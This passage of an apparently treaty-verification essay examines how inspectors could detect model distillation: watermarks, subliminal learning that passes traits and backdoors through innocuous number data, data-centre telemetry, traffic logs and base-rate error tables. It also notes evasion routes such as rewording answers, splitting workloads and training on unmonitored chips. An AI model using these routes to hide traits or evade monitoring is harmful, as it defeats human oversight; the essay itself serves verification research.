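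Even a perfect proof would show only which text the student learned from, not who wrote it. A developer could claim that contractors had written Case A's 800,000 answers. Inspectors could test the text itself for a watermark, which is much easier than finding traces in a student. If 60% of the tokens in a text were green instead of 50%, 1,000 tokens would give a p-value of about 2 × 10^−9. MIRI's draft would give inspectors the training data for runs above its reporting threshold, but Case A falls below that threshold.

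### Subliminal learning

Reading the data can't rule out a teacher's influence, because a model can pass on traits through text that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment:

1. The researchers instructed a teacher to be obsessed with cats.
2. They had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". The resulting data did not mention cats.
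3. They fine-tuned a student on the numbers.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal, and it sometimes answered with enthusiasm for cats.

The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

The usual explanation is that teacher and student started as the same model. The instruction about cats also slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. When an identical model learns to produce those numbers, its parameters move in the teacher's direction, so it also picks up the preference for cats. A different model can learn the same numbers through other parameter changes. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred cats named cats 1.2% of the time, down from 2.0% before training.

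Newer evidence challenges this condition. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that the effect does not require the same starting weights, pre-training text, size or architecture. However, it describes earlier evidence of transfer between different models as limited. It also found that the effect does not depend on LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights, contrary to the title of the paper that describes the cat experiment. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the effect seems fragile and leaves closed frontier models to future work.

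A distiller could hardly use number sequences to transfer a large teacher's skill in mathematics. Most experiments test the transfer of simple preferences. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that transferred backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input) and one artificial ability, predicting the output of a small random network. For a compute cap, the finding mainly means that inspectors need to know which model generated a dataset, even if every line looks harmless.

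Inspectors might also look for hidden traits directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies them from the changes in the student's weights, without the training data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that doesn't require knowing which trait to look for. The researchers tested it on only one 7-billion-parameter model, and the method assumes that the trait shows up consistently across tasks, which a backdoor may not.

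### Watching the data centre

A teacher model does the same computation when it generates training data as when it answers customers. In both cases it processes a prompt and generates tokens one at a time, so the chips' power use and memory traffic look alike. The main difference is what happens to the text afterwards. Inspectors may not be able to detect distillation from the volume of text either. If a provider's models generate 1 trillion tokens a day, all the answers for Case A make up 0.4% of one day's output.

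Current monitoring research mostly tries to separate training from inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) trained a classifier on readings that chips already provide. The readings came from 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, and 59 other workloads. Such a tool might find the student's training run, but it would correctly label the teacher's work as inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI report, adds that the size of a workload is a poor clue for treaty inspectors, because a government could split a large job into many innocent-looking ones.

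On-policy distillation may be easier to recognise, because it uses the teacher in a way that ordinary customers rarely need. The teacher scores text that another model has written, and its probabilities are sent to a training cluster for hours or days.

Inspectors could learn much more from logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic into and out of a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of prompts, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests, to check that the declared model produced the declared answers.

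These checks establish what the teacher wrote, but not why. To prove distillation, inspectors would have to compare the teacher's logged answers with the student's training data. If hundreds of thousands of answers matched, an innocent explanation would be unlikely. Rewording the answers would prevent exact matches, but if a model did this at a monitored site, the logs would show the teacher's answers among its inputs. Privacy would be a bigger obstacle than storage, because the logs would contain customers' conversations, while 1 trillion tokens take up only about 4 terabytes.

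None of this covers sites outside the monitoring system. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges this limit for its own proposal. If the distiller trains the student on 16 unmonitored H100s, inspectors may have the teacher's logs but no training record to compare them with.

### Enough for a finding, or only for an inquiry?

As with the detector for API accounts, if violations are rare, many of the models that a test flags will be legal. Suppose inspectors test 2,000 declared models, of which 100 (5%) break the rule. A test with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of the violators. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags 95 of the 1,900 legal models. Of the 185 flagged models, 49% are then violators.

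The table applies the same calculation to other error rates. The studies' figures are optimistic for a treaty because the researchers used small student models and mostly cooperative conditions.

| Test | Violators flagged, out of 100 | Legal models flagged, out of 1,900 | Share of flagged models that are violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 5% false positives | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| The same, confirmed by an equally good independent test | 81 | 5 | 94% |
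| Chang and colleagues, easier watermark setting | 79 | 2 | 98% |
| The same watermark after moderate rewording, with 5% false positives | 33 | 95 | 26% |
| Rawat and colleagues, unfamiliar teacher | 68 | 500 | 12% |

A second test helps this much only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If both tests react to a common writing style, for example, they might give false positives for the same developer.

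A treaty body could reasonably base a finding on the following evidence:

- *Matching records.* The student's proven training data contain a large number of the teacher's logged answers.
- *A watermark.* The test has a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower, and the owner deposited the key beforehand. This proves training on the teacher's text, but the body would still need evidence of the quantity and of what the developer knew.
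- *A false declaration.* Repeating the declared training gives a clearly different model, and technical error can't explain the difference. This proves that the record is wrong, not that there was a teacher.

Teacher tracing, unusual data-centre activity and suspected hidden traits justify only an inquiry, in which inspectors could demand the weights, data and logs. A negative result from any of these tests doesn't clear a developer. Chang and colleagues' detector, for example, found almost no sign of distillation when they asked student models trained on mathematics text about programming.

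A treaty could reduce the burden of proof by making it a violation to train a model without keeping the required records. Inspectors could then act against a developer who had destroyed the evidence, without proving that the model was distilled.
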